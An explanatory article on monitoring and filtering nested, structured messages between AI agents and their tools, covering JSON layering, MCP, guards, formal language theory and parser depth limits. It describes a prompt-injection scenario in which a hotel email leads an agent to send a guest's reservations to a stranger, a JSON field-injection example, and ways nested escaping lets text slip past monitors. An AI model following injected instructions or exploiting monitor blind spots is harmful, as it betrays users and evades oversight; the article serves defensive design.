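# Filtering and Monitoring Structured, Nested Inputs and Outputs of AI Systems

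## What does a monitor have to read when an AI system sends or receives a structured message?

Filtering and monitoring structured messages means inspecting the formatted data that passes between an AI model and the programs around it, to record, change or stop messages that break a rule or would do harm. Here, "model" means a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text in reply to what it receives. On its own, a model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, lets it act over several steps, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or changing a hotel booking. The harness sends the model its messages, reads the replies and carries out the actions that the model requests.

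Each such request is a tool call, a structured message that names one tool and gives the arguments to run it with. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes a cycle of five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model replies with a tool call; the application runs its own code with the arguments; it sends the output back; and the model writes an answer or makes further calls. The model does not run the code itself. Google's *Function calling* labels that step "Your Responsibility", meaning the developer's, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has the same rule for tools that a developer defines. Another program can therefore inspect the call and refuse it before the code runs. Developers cannot do this with tools that the provider runs on its own side. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of web search, whose results go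 straight into the model's answer.

Most of these messages travel as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format with two kinds of container. An object, written in braces, pairs names with values, and an array, written in square brackets, lists values in order. A value can be a string, a number, true, false, null or another container, so containers can be nested. A parser is a program that turns the text into this structure. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields and types a message may have. For example, a booking tool's schema might require a text field for the booking number and a whole number of nights.

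Several components may read a message on its way. A monitor reads it and records or reports what it finds. A filter blocks, removes or rewrites content. A guard is a filter that decides whether a message may pass or a tool call may run. A guard model is a guard that decides using a trained model instead of fixed rules. The executor is the program that runs approved tool calls.

### A booking change, layer by layer

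Suppose a guest asks an agent to move a hotel stay to 4 December and to warn the hotel of a late arrival. The model picks a tool named `change_booking`. OpenAI's interface returns an object with an array of output items, and one of them has the following form (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "change_booking",
  "arguments": "{\"booking_id\":\"R-4821\",\"changes\":{\"check_in\":\"2026-12-04\",\"nights\":2},\"note\":\"Arriving about 22:00\"}"
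}
```

In an OpenAI function call, the value of `arguments` is a string that contains a second JSON document. A JSON parser treats it like any other string and does not parse its contents. Reading the individual arguments requires a second parse, which OpenAI's sample code performs just before it runs the function.

The nesting depth a program measures, meaning the number of containers open at a given point, depends on whether it also parses the arguments string. The outer parse opens the response object, the output array and the item, for a depth of three. Parsing the string opens the arguments object and `changes`, which brings the depth to five.

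Other providers structure the same request differently. In Anthropic's format, the call is a block of type `tool_use` whose `input` field is an object, so a single parse reaches all five levels. Google also delivers the arguments as an object, named `args`, but nests them more deeply, so the `changes` object would be at depth nine along the path in its sample code. A monitor written for Anthropic's format will not find the booking number in OpenAI's format until someone adds the second parse, and a depth limit tuned on one format may be wrong for another.

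The booking service makes the change and returns a confirmation email with a calendar file attached. The harness sends this back to the model as a tool result:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "output": "{\"status\":\"changed\",\"email\":\"Subject: Your new dates\\r\\nContent-Type: multipart/mixed; boundary=b1\\r\\n\\r\\n--b1\\r\\nContent-Type: text/plain\\r\\n\\r\\nSee you on 4 December.\\r\\n--b1\\r\\nContent-Type: text/calendar\\r\\nContent-Transfer-Encoding: base64\\r\\n\\r\\nQkVHSU46VkNBTEVOREFS...\\r\\n--b1--\"}"
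}
```

A monitor needs five decoding steps to read the attachment in this message. A JSON parser reads the item, and a second JSON parse opens the `output` string. A mail parser then splits the email at the lines marked `--b1`. Next, a decoder converts the attachment from base64, a code that writes arbitrary bytes with 64 ordinary characters; the characters shown become `BEGIN:VCALENDAR`, the first line of a calendar file. Finally, a calendar parser reads the entries, which can themselves contain entries. Each layer of JSON also adds backslashes to escape special characters. A quotation mark in the email would take one backslash in the inner JSON document and three in the outer one, so a plain search of the raw message for a phrase containing a quotation mark or a line break finds nothing.

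The email is a multi-part message, in which each part has its own type. Model interfaces can also divide messages into typed parts. A tool result in Anthropic's format can hold a list of text, image, document and search-result blocks, so the harness could have passed on the letter and the calendar file as separate blocks, with types that a monitor can read directly. OpenAI leaves the format of a result string to the developer and says that the model will interpret it as needed. In that case, no program between the booking service and the model has to open the inner layers. For a monitor to detect what the attachment contains, somebody has to build a mail parser, a decoder and a calendar parser into it.

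### Who takes each layer apart

The harness still has to reach the booking service, and many systems do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP defines three roles: the host, which is the AI application; the client, a connector inside the host; and the server, a service that offers tools or information. Their messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing requests to another program and the replies as JSON objects. The current MCP revision dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.

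Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the most relevant part of the specification, defines two exchanges. A client uses `tools/list` to get each available tool's name, description and input schema, and `tools/call` to name a tool and supply its arguments, as an object rather than a string. The harness in the example therefore parses OpenAI's string and writes the contents into an MCP request, where `changes` is at depth four. The guard may have read the string while the executor acts on the MCP request, and the two programs can interpret them differently. A later section covers this problem.

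MCP results also have multiple parts. Their `content` list can mix text, images, audio, embedded resources and resource links, and a separate field, `structuredContent`, can hold any JSON value. To support older clients, the specification advises servers that use this field to repeat the JSON as a string in a text block. In practice, the two may differ. In one of the specification's examples, the text lists two users with their email addresses, while the structured field also includes their identification numbers. A monitor that reads only one can miss what the other contains. With a resource link, the message contains only an address, and the content arrives later if the client fetches it.

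Some strings that look opaque can be decoded and read. When an MCP server interrupts a call to ask for more input, it can attach a `requestState` string for the client to send back with the answer. The sample value in the specification decodes from base64 to a small JSON object that gives New York as the location.

Requests from clients to servers often pass through a gateway, a program that forwards them and can apply rules common to many tools. Reading every message body takes time, so the July revision requires a request over HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, to repeat the method and the tool's name in its headers. The release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) says that gateways can route and authorise requests using those headers, without parsing the JSON. The server must then check that the headers match the body, and Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless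 updates* explains that the server rejects the request if they don't. A tool's author can also have individual arguments copied into headers, but only strings, integers and true-or-false values. In the booking example, a gateway that reads only the headers could learn that someone is calling `change_booking` for R-4821, but it would not see the note unless the tool's author had marked the note for copying.

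The example takes the following path, shown with the component that usually parses each layer. The client library is code the provider supplies to handle traffic with its interface.

| Layer | Component that takes it apart |
|---|---|
| Raw text from the model | Provider's server, which turns it into typed items |
| Body of the provider's reply (outer JSON) | Client library |
| `arguments` string (second JSON document) | Harness, and any guard that checks the values |
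| Headers of the MCP request | Gateway |
| Body of the MCP request | MCP server, which passes the values to the executor |
| `output` string (JSON around the email) | A monitor on the return path, if there is one; the model reads it as text |
| Email parts, base64 code, calendar file | A monitor with the right parsers, if there is one |

What a monitor sees, and whether it is complete, depends on the monitor's position in this chain. When a reply is streamed, OpenAI's interface sends a call's arguments in fragments and marks the end with an event that contains the whole call. A guard that acts before that event has only part of the arguments to check. A monitor also has to look past the first call it finds, because one reply may contain several, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does. Some tools don't take JSON arguments. OpenAI's custom tools accept free text, such as a Python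 program, and a monitor needs a parser for that language to analyze the text's structure.

Besides calls and results, a monitor has to read tool definitions and error messages. OpenAI inserts the definitions of the available tools into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input, so a description written by an outside server becomes part of what the model reads. Under the MCP specification, clients are to treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. MCP separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from errors that occur while running a tool. It recommends passing errors from running a tool to the model so that the model can correct itself. Anthropic reports that its model Claude retries an invalid request two or three times before giving up, so a monitor may see several slightly different versions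 of one call.

### Well formed, permitted, harmful

Once a component has the message in parts, it can ask three different things about it, and they need different machinery.

Parsers check a message's syntax, such as whether its braces close and its strings are valid, and schema validators check whether its fields and types match the schema. A `change_booking` call fails validation if it has no booking number, or if it has "two" where the schema requires the number 2. Providers can do some of these checks during generation. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls adhere to the schema, provided that the schema forbids additional fields and marks every field as required. However, strict mode does not support some schema features. If a developer leaves the setting out, one of OpenAI's two interfaces tries to convert the schema and falls back to best effort when it cannot, while the other does not use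 strict mode by default. A later guard therefore has no reason to assume that the provider has already enforced the schema, and MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs regardless. A server that declares an output schema must also follow it in its results, but the client is only advised to check them.

A well-formed call may still be one that this agent isn't allowed to make for this guest. Written rules determine what is permitted, and a gateway or a rule-based guard usually applies them. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* puts such rules at the gateway, apart from the tool's code, so that a company can change a spending limit without redeploying the tool. Its examples are a payment below an approved threshold and a date within an acceptable range. For conditions that relate several values, such as a start date that must precede an end date, it recommends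 a separate logical check. It also warns against validating what users type while trusting what the model generates. For the booking, the rules might require that R-4821 belong to the logged-in guest and that the new dates add no more than a set amount to the bill. Checking either rule requires the decoded values, and checking the first also requires information from outside the message.

Harm that depends on context is harder to identify. The hotel's email could also have told the agent to forward the guest's other reservations to an unknown address, and the agent could have complied by calling `send_email`. That call would parse, match its schema, and pass a rule that lets the agent send email. But the guest would never have asked for it. The instruction would have come from text in a tool result, an attack known as prompt injection, and the call itself might show no sign of this.

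To notice it, a component has to read the call together with what came before. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of methods for tracking what agents do, uses "trace" for the record of a run, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and final responses. The survey notes that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, a distinction that fits the example. It also found little reporting, in the works reviewed, of traces that reveal later tampering, so a monitor that relies on a log may have to assume that nobody has altered it. The July revision of MCP adds another reason to look beyond a single message. It removed sessions from the protocol, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that servers that keep information between calls now issue handles,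 which are identifiers passed back as ordinary arguments. A call that adds an item to basket `bsk_a1b2c3` does not show what the basket already holds.

Fixed rules handle such judgements badly, so a guard model or a person usually makes them. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show users the inputs before sending them. A human reviewer depends on the parsers as much as a program does. If the client displays the hotel's email but leaves the attachment as a line of base64, the guest approves the file without being able to read it.

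## Why is nesting without a limit hard to parse?

Before a guard can check the number of nights in a booking call, a parser has to work out which braces match. The `nights` field is inside `changes`, which is inside the arguments object, and JSON's grammar sets no limit on how deep nesting can go. A program with a fixed amount of memory can follow nesting only to a fixed depth. Formal language theory explains why, and it also identifies checks that a parser cannot do even if it can handle nesting.

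### Matched brackets

In formal language theory, a language is any set of strings, such as the set of all well-formed JSON texts. A recogniser is a machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts it if it belongs to the set. Theorists sort languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. The simplest kind, the finite-state machine, moves between a fixed number of states as it reads and has no other memory. The languages it can recognise are called regular. Many text filters use search patterns called regular expressions. In their textbook form, these patterns describe the same regular languages, though some software extends them.

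The strings of square brackets in which every bracket has a partner, such as `[[][]]`, do not form a regular language. To see why, suppose that a machine with n states accepted exactly these strings. Give it n opening brackets, and note its state before the first one and after each one. That makes n + 1 observations of at most n different states, so the machine must be in the same state after i brackets as after j brackets, for some i smaller than j.

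If i closing brackets follow the i openings, the machine has to accept the string, because the brackets match. But the machine was in the same state after j openings, so it also accepts j openings followed by i closings, which leaves j − i brackets open. The argument works for any number of states n. For example, a machine with 1,000 states gives a wrong answer on some string that opens no more than 1,000 brackets.

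A stack solves the problem. It is a list in which the machine can add (push) or remove (pop) items only at the top. The recogniser pushes the type of each opening bracket. At each closing bracket, it pops an item and checks that the types match. It accepts the input if every check succeeds and the stack is empty at the end. A counter would be enough for one type of bracket, but JSON has two. In `[{]}`, the counts balance for both types, but the input is invalid because `]` arrives while `{` is on top of the stack.

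A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and the languages such machines can recognise are called context-free. A grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules, can define the same languages. Three rules are enough for JSON's two kinds of bracket: S can become nothing, `[S]S` or `{S}S`. The term "context-free" refers to the fact that these rules apply to S regardless of what is on either side of it.

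A language is deterministic context-free if some pushdown automaton can recognise it without ever having a choice of moves, as with the bracket language. Some context-free languages are not deterministic. For example, suppose a format uses the same marks, `|` and `!`, both to open and to close, and all the openings come first. Then `|!!|` and `|!!||!!|` are both valid. After four characters, the machine cannot determine whether it has reached the end of the shorter string or the middle of the longer one. A pushdown automaton can recognise this format only if it may pursue several possible runs and accept when one succeeds. A real parser has to simulate this by backtracking or by keeping several partial parses at once.

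JSON's brackets are easier still, since each character alone determines whether the machine pushes or pops. Languages with this property are called visibly pushdown. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (Lampesberger, 2013) uses them to model XML, a text format whose opening and closing tags serve as brackets. The property is useful for comparing two parsers.

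### What a depth limit changes

The proof relies on strings that can nest as deeply as the machine has states. If a parser refuses anything beyond a depth of d, only finitely many stacks are possible. With nothing open there is one. With one container open there are two, because the container may be an object or an array; with two open there are four, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1

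A finite-state machine can therefore check the brackets with one state for each possible stack and one more for rejected input. It needs all of these states because each stack requires a different sequence of closing brackets, and a machine that used one state for two stacks would accept the wrong sequence for one of them.

| Maximum depth | Possible stacks |
|---|---|
| 5 (the booking call, with its string parsed) | 63 |
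| 15 | 65,535 |
| 32 | 8,589,934,591 |
| 64 | about 3.7 × 10^19 |

A table of all the states fits easily in memory at depth 15, but at depth 64 it would take up about 37 million terabytes, even with only one byte for each state.

A stack covers the same 64 levels with 64 bits, one per level, where 0 stands for an array and 1 for an object, plus a small counter for the current depth. This is still formally a finite-state machine, because the bits and the counter can take only a finite number of values, but nobody has to write out its transitions. The parser shifts a bit in at each opening bracket. At each closing bracket, it checks that the last bit matches the bracket's type and shifts it out. Each additional level adds one bit to the stack, whereas it would double the size of the table. The remaining rules of JSON, such as the comma between two values, need only a handful of states, which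 never go on the stack. The small size also makes the design practical as a circuit, which a later section describes.

The drawback of a depth limit is that the parser also rejects harmless documents that exceed it.

### What a stack cannot check

Suppose a parser should reject an object if its two members have the same name. The parser can push the first name onto a stack letter by letter, but this leaves the last letter on top, and the comparison with the second name has to start with the first letter. To reach that letter, the parser must discard all the others.

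A deterministic pushdown automaton cannot recognise that two names of any length differ, however it uses its stack. If one could, another with its answers swapped could recognise that the names are equal. Ganty, Köpf and Valero (2016) prove in *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* that no pushdown automaton can recognise equality between strings of unlimited length, and neither can any finite set of them that accepts an input only when every member does.

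Ordinary software detects repeated names by keeping a table of the names it has seen in the current object, which is a more flexible memory than a stack. A strict schema makes this easier. If the schema allows only `booking_id`, `changes` and `note`, the parser needs just three bits per object to record which names have appeared. The check matters because programs handle repeated names differently, as discussed in a later section.

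Comparing fields is hard for the same reason. The hotel's email declares the boundary `b1` in its header, and the line before each part has to repeat that string. A rule that the departure date must follow the arrival date also compares two strings. Ganty and colleagues propose a remedy that also begins with a limit, this time on the length of the strings.

To test whether two adjacent strings of n characters are equal, they write n small grammars. The first requires only that the first characters match, the second only that the second characters match, and so on. The strings are equal if the input passes all n. Each grammar grows in proportion to n, while a single grammar for the whole comparison would grow exponentially. They extend the method to strings that are further apart, such as the boundary lines in an email. Comparing the order of two strings takes 2n grammars, combined with "and",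 "or" and "not". For example, one date precedes another if it has the smaller digit at the first position where they differ. Comparing two ten-character dates in the form 2026-12-04 would take twenty small grammars.

A length field is a number that gives how many characters follow, like the Content-Length header of a web message. If the number of digits has no limit, no finite set of context-free parsers can check length fields, even when the parsers are combined. If the limit is n digits, a single context-free grammar of size proportional to n is enough. A finite-state machine could also check them, but by the same repeated-state argument it would need a separate state for every possible length, which is 65,536 states for a 16-bit field.

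To test the method in practice, Ganty and colleagues built HTTPValidator, a checker for web messages. It combines a grammar of 1,013 rules for the general syntax with 871 rules for length fields, three small grammars for version numbers and 260 regular expressions for other constraints. They ran it on 239 messages, some taken from real traffic, and compared its verdicts with those of HTTPolice, a hand-written checker. The checkers disagreed on two messages. HTTPValidator was about four times as fast, taking 16.1 seconds against 60, though it runs as compiled code and HTTPolice does not.

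This result is encouraging for a guard but incomplete. HTTPValidator returns only yes or no and extracts no values, so a guard that has to look up who owns booking R-4821 still needs an ordinary parser. Both disagreements arose because HTTPolice checked whether the JSON or XML in the message body was well formed and HTTPValidator did not.

### Documents inside strings

When a string contains a document, as OpenAI's `arguments` does, that document needs a second parse, with its own stack and a depth count that starts again from zero. A limit of 64 levels per parse therefore allows 64 levels in each layer of embedded text.

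The order of the steps matters too. Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe (2015), in *Towards More Security in Data Exchange*, work it out for nested languages in general. The sender encodes the innermost document first and then each layer around it. The receiver goes the other way: it parses the outer layer, decodes its strings, and only then parses what they contain. Programs that paste text into a template often skip the encoding. Suppose that a harness puts a guest's note between `{"note":"` and `"}`, and the guest writes `22:00","nights":"9`. Here is the result without encoding, and then with it:

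```
{"note":"22:00","nights":"9"}
{"note":"22:00\",\"nights\":\"9"}
```

The first object has two fields, one of which the guest inserted. The second has only the note. This attack is called injection. A guard that parses the finished message cannot detect it from the syntax, because both objects are well formed.

The encoding also makes messages longer, and the growth is easy to calculate. JSON encoders normally put a backslash before every quotation mark and before every backslash. If a quotation mark has b backslashes in front of it, the next layer doubles them and adds one for the mark itself, which gives 2b + 1. Starting from zero, the count runs 1, 3, 7, 15, and after n layers it is 2^n − 1:

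```
no layer    "
1 layer     \"
2 layers    \\\"
3 layers    \\\\\\\"
```

A limit on message size does not by itself keep embedding shallow. With ordinary backslash escapes, one quotation mark would have 1,048,575 backslashes in front of it after 20 layers and take up a megabyte. But JSON also allows a longer escape, which writes any character as `\u` and four hexadecimal digits of its code. A quotation mark becomes `\u0022`, and at the next layer its backslash becomes `\u005c`, so each further layer adds just five characters. After 20 layers, the same quotation mark takes 101 characters. Someone can therefore hide text many layers down in a short message, so a monitor that unpacks embedded documents needs a limit on the number of layers as well as on size and on the depth within each layer.

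### Language-theoretic security

The classes of language also underlie language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out its central claim that the more computing power it takes to recognise a program's valid inputs, the harder it is to secure the program's handling of them.

Sassaman and colleagues argue that a program can reliably reject bad input only if it can recognise good input. This requires a recogniser at least as powerful as the input language demands, so a regular expression is not enough for nested data. For some languages, no algorithm is certain to stop with a correct answer, so no amount of testing or patching will produce a complete check. A parser with more power than it needs also adds risk, because a flaw can let an attacker run unintended computations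 through crafted input, and the extra power gives the attacker more capabilities to exploit. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the simplest input language that serves the purpose, leave out unnecessary recursive structures, and use a parser no stronger than the language requires.

Their second principle is that the parsers in a system made of several components must be equivalent. This applies directly to guards. A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether the equivalence of two grammars or automata is decidable depends on the class of language, as follows.

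| Class of language | Do both define the same language? | Does one language contain the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visibly pushdown | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The result on equivalence for deterministic languages comes from a 2001 proof by Géraud Sénizergues, which Sassaman and colleagues cite. Lampesberger reports the entries for visibly pushdown languages, which hold when both automata treat the same symbols as opening and the same symbols as closing.

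Containment is usually more useful than equivalence for checking a guard. The guard is meant to be stricter than the executor, so the two should not accept the same messages. Its designer wants to show that every message the guard accepts belongs to a set known to be safe. No algorithm can decide this for deterministic context-free languages in general, but one can for formats like JSON or XML, where the brackets determine when the parser pushes to or pops from its stack.

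These results apply to grammars and automata, but many parsers are handwritten in general-purpose languages, and equivalence is undecidable for arbitrary programs. Even two parsers that accept exactly the same texts can extract different values from them.

Sassaman and colleagues argue that a monitor placed in front of a vulnerable program must read input the same way the program does. If the input language is too complex, nobody can verify that the monitor does this, and the designer has replaced one undecidable problem with another. They add that refining the monitor's model of the program can make the problem worse, because a more complex model is harder to verify.

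### How good the evidence is

The evidence for LangSec consists mainly of cases. The case most relevant to nesting concerns SQL, the database query language. Several tools defended databases against injected queries by modelling the permitted queries as a finite-state machine. The developers of one tool justified this by reporting that, in practice, they found no function that wraps text around the result of a call to itself, the pattern that generates matched brackets. But Sassaman and colleagues searched PostgreSQL's grammar and found four rules or groups of rules with such nesting, including those for parentheses and for expressions inside expressions.

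The gap between the model and the database is real, but the developers had described the queries that applications generate, while the grammar shows what the database accepts. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that tools of this type had done well on the standard collections of attacks. They doubt that the tools would withstand an attacker who aimed at the gap, but they argue this from the grammar and did not test it.

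Another of their cases involves the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker requests a certificate for `www.paypal.com\x00.badguy.com`, where `\x00` stands for a character with the code zero. The issuing authority reads the whole name, which belongs to the attacker's domain, but some browsers treated the zero as the end of the text and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. This is strong evidence that it is dangerous for programs to read the same message differently. It is less relevant to classes of language, because a finite-state machine can easily recognise a zero character.

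A format's language class can also mislead about how hard the format is to check. Sassaman and colleagues hold that a length field puts a format, such as the Internet Protocol, beyond the context-free languages. Ganty and colleagues point out that the protocol's length field has 16 bits, which makes the language of such fields finite and therefore regular. Any format becomes regular once every part of it has a maximum size. The difficulty of checking it then depends on the size of its smallest practical description, as with the 64 bits that replace an impossible table. The advice to keep inputs simple still holds, but a regular format may need a large or complex checker.

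The evidence is thinner for AI systems. In *Research Report*, von Hippel and Miyazono, who advocate the approach, argue that tool calls and structured model outputs are LangSec problems. They write that developers extend the parsers for these outputs feature by feature and run them unprotected alongside the main application. An attacker could then use prompt injection to make the model produce an object that exploits a flaw in the parser. A firm that routes requests to language models told them that 32.7 per cent of its traffic involved tool calls and 21.2 per cent structured outputs, so the exposure is considerable. They also surveyed five founders of AI start-ups, a sample they call anecdotal. Only one had developed a custom parser, so the survey offers little evidence that fragile custom parsers are the norm.

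*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to apply the principles to agents. It presents a message language designed to remain deterministic context-free even when agents add vocabulary to it. An agent can send another agent a vocabulary of new message types, each shorthand for a longer standard message. The receiver rejects any definition that refers back to itself, directly or through others, and any that declares a nesting depth above 64 or an expanded size above 8,192 characters. Combining two deterministic languages does not always produce a deterministic one, so each message in a new vocabulary must begin with that vocabulary's name so that the parser can select the right rules. O'Connor used a proof checker to verify 176 theorems about the design, including that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows and that additions keep the language deterministic.

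Regular languages can express nested messages where the limit of 64 applies, so the size of the table is a better reason for using a stack than O'Connor's, which is that regular languages cannot express nesting. Under the design's restriction, a definition also cannot compute a checksum over other fields, add up the lines of an invoice or require that a reply carry the thread number of an earlier message. Application code has to do all of that, and the proofs do not cover it.

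### Form and meaning

Critics can object that none of this addresses the main danger. The `send_email` call that would have passed the guest's reservations to a stranger had valid syntax, so even a perfect recogniser would have accepted it. O'Connor concedes that CBCL guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement" between agents.

Sassaman and colleagues consider an input valid if it belongs to the language and then leads to a permitted change in the program's state. The parser checks the first condition, and the rest of the program checks the second. The parser's check comes first because rules about meaning need the decoded values. For example, the program can't reliably enforce a limit on the number of nights if the parser gets `nights` wrong.

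A narrower language can also exclude some harmful meanings. Dejector, a tool that Patterson presented with Robert Hansen in 2005, starts from a list of known good database queries and cuts the SQL grammar down to the rules needed to produce them. A query with any other structure fails to parse, whatever its author intended. Similarly, a developer could define `send_email` without a recipient field and have the executor always write to the guest, so that no call could direct the email to the stranger.

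This answer works for fields with a few permitted values, but it weakens as a field allows more text. O'Connor argues that CBCL counters the parser-level weakness behind prompt injection because its parser always distinguishes a definition from the content of a message. The parser may well do so, but CBCL's simplest message, `tell`, carries a string of free text. If a language model reads that string, the grammar doesn't limit what the text may cause the model to do.

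## What depth and size limits do real systems set, and what happens when they are reached?

JSON's standard lets each parser set its own maximum depth. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard RFC 8259, requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar, but adds that "An implementation may set limits on the maximum depth of nesting." Parsers may also limit the size of a text, the range and precision of numbers, and the length of strings. The standard gives no figures, and the documentation of Jansson, a JSON library for C, notes that there is no recommended depth and no minimum that a parser has to support. Two parsers can therefore both follow the standard and disagree about whether to accept a deeply nested message.

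### How deep nesting exhausts the call stack

Many parsers are recursive. When the function that reads a value finds an opening bracket, it calls itself to read what is inside. The program stores each unfinished call's variables, and where to continue afterwards, in a frame on the call stack, a region of memory reserved for frames. After reading `[[[`, the parser has three extra frames on the stack and can't remove any until it finds a closing bracket. *bad json parsers*, lovasoa's comparison of how parsers cope with deep nesting, notes that the call stack is usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the available memory. Deeply nested input therefore exhausts the stack long before it exhausts memory.

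Go's *encoding/json*, a note on a change to the Go language's JSON package, reports that the default 1 GB stack limit on a 64-bit system has room for about 2.8 million frames of recursive parsing. Each level therefore takes up roughly 360 bytes of stack, but the sender needs only one opening bracket to create it.

A stack overflow in a Rust program is "an abort, not a catchable panic", according to Apache Arrow's *MAX_NESTING_DEPTH*. The program cannot recover from it, so the whole process ends, along with any other requests it was handling. A guard that crashes this way returns no verdict.

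An iterative parser avoids this by using a loop instead of calling itself. It keeps its own stack in ordinary memory and checks the depth against a limit before adding a level, so exceeding the limit produces an error that the program can handle. With simdjson, a C++ parser, a developer can reserve memory in advance for documents up to a chosen length and depth.

The following procedure checks only the depth:

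```
depth = 0; in_string = false; escaped = false
for each character c:
    if in_string:
        if escaped:          escaped = false
        else if c is \ :     escaped = true
        else if c is " :     in_string = false
    else if c is " :         in_string = true
    else if c is { or [ :
        depth = depth + 1
        if depth > limit:    reject
    else if c is } or ] :
        depth = depth - 1
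        if depth < 0:        reject
if depth > 0 or in_string:   reject
```

The depth check needs one counter and two flags, however long the message is. It ignores brackets inside strings, so a guest can write "[late]" in a note without affecting the result. Because `arguments` is also a string, the harness has to run the counter again on its decoded contents.

The counter leaves the parser behind it to check that `]` closes `[`. It also assumes that this parser accepts only standard JSON, but some parsers allow comments, according to an article on testing JSON parsers (seriot.ch, 2016). A quotation mark in a comment would make the counter treat the brackets after it as text. Building the counter into the parser removes this risk.

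Overflows can also happen after parsing. The documentation of serde_json, the main JSON library for Rust, warns that printing a deep structure or freeing its memory may exhaust the stack even if parsing it did not. *Parsing must reject deeply nested JSON objects and arrays*, an issue report for a library that handles identity tokens, describes a structure about 5,000 levels deep that overflowed the stack when the program wrote it out as JSON, as it might for a log. The planned fix was to check the depth first. A monitor needs the same check because it logs messages even if it never acts on them.

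### Default limits in common libraries

Default depth limits in libraries range from 32 to 10,000 levels, and some libraries set none. Go's developers chose 10,000 as a balance between preventing overflows and rejecting legitimate documents, and it is less than 1 per cent of the depth at which their parser would run out of stack. Microsoft's *JsonSerializerOptions.MaxDepth Property* gives a default of 64 for .NET's built-in library, and *Newtonsoft.Json has already supported MaxDepth* reports the same default for an older .NET library. C++ Alliance's *parse_options::max_depth* gives a default of 32 for the C++ library Boost.JSON.

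The Java library Jackson allows 1,000 levels of nesting in version 2 and 500 in version 3. According to Jackson's *StreamWriteConstraints.java* (2026), the limit of 500 also applies to the JSON that a program writes. Python's *json* module has no limit except the interpreter's own, and its documentation recommends limiting the size of data from untrusted sources. Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for exchanging messages between programs, has limits that differ by programming language, according to its *Proto Limits*. Engineers compiled that list from experience, and parts of it may be out of date.

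Go's JSON package does not let users lower its nesting limit. AnnaShaleva (2023) reported in *Find a replacement for JSON library* that deeply nested requests could therefore disrupt a server, and proposed switching libraries. Running the counter above before the parser would also work.

| Library | Default maximum depth | Can a developer change it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost.JSON (C++) | 32 | Yes | C++ Alliance |
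| System.Text.Json (.NET) | 64 | Yes | Microsoft |
| Protocol Buffers for C++ and Java | 100 | Varies | Protocol Buffers |
| serde_json (Rust) | 128 | Can be switched off | Apache Arrow, serde_json |
| Jackson 3 (Java) | 500 | Yes | Jackson |
| Jackson 2 (Java) | 1,000 | Yes | Jackson |
| Jansson (C) | 2,048 | In the library's configuration file | Jansson |
| encoding/json (Go) | 10,000 | No | Go, AnnaShaleva |
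| Protocol Buffers for Go | 10,000, with a plan to reduce it to 100 | Yes | Protocol Buffers |
| simdjson (C++) | The constant `DEFAULT_MAX_DEPTH` | Yes, when reserving memory | simdjson |
| json (Python) | None of its own | Only through the interpreter | Python |

Programs count depth differently, so the same numerical limit can allow different amounts of nesting. Vector, a program that processes logs, documents an example in *MAX_VALUE_NESTING_FRAMES*. The library it uses to read Protocol Buffers stops after 100 recursive calls. Each nested object in Vector's data uses three of these calls, and each array uses two. The wrappers around the data also use some, so Vector allows 96 calls for the data itself, which is enough for 32 nested objects or 48 nested arrays. The library has no such limit when writing, so without this check Vector could send a message that the receiver could not read.

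Differences between implementations of one format cause the same trouble. When the Go implementation of Protocol Buffers gained its limit, the developers argued in the change note that all implementations should accept an input or all should reject it. This is not yet the case, because the default limit is 10,000 in Go and 100 in Java.

### Limits on schemas

Model providers also set limits on the schemas that developers submit, which the provider uses to constrain the model's output. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* supports a subset of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* likewise follows JSON Schema with some limitations. The company dottxt, which offers a competing service, compared the providers' documentation:

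| Limit on the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 10 levels | None documented | None documented |
| Total properties | 5,000 | None documented | None documented |
| Listed permitted values | 1,000 | None documented | None documented |
| Definitions that refer to themselves | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Anthropic also allows at most 24 optional parameters per request. Some limits may be undocumented. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes Google's warning that its interface may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that developers have to find the threshold by trial and error.

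OpenAI's limits used to be lower. *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, a question on OpenAI's forum about how to count properties and depth, quotes an earlier limit of 100 properties and five levels of nesting. *How to use Structured Outputs with Azure OpenAI LLMs* gives the same two figures for Microsoft's hosted version of the models, and a limit of 15,000 characters on names and listed values.

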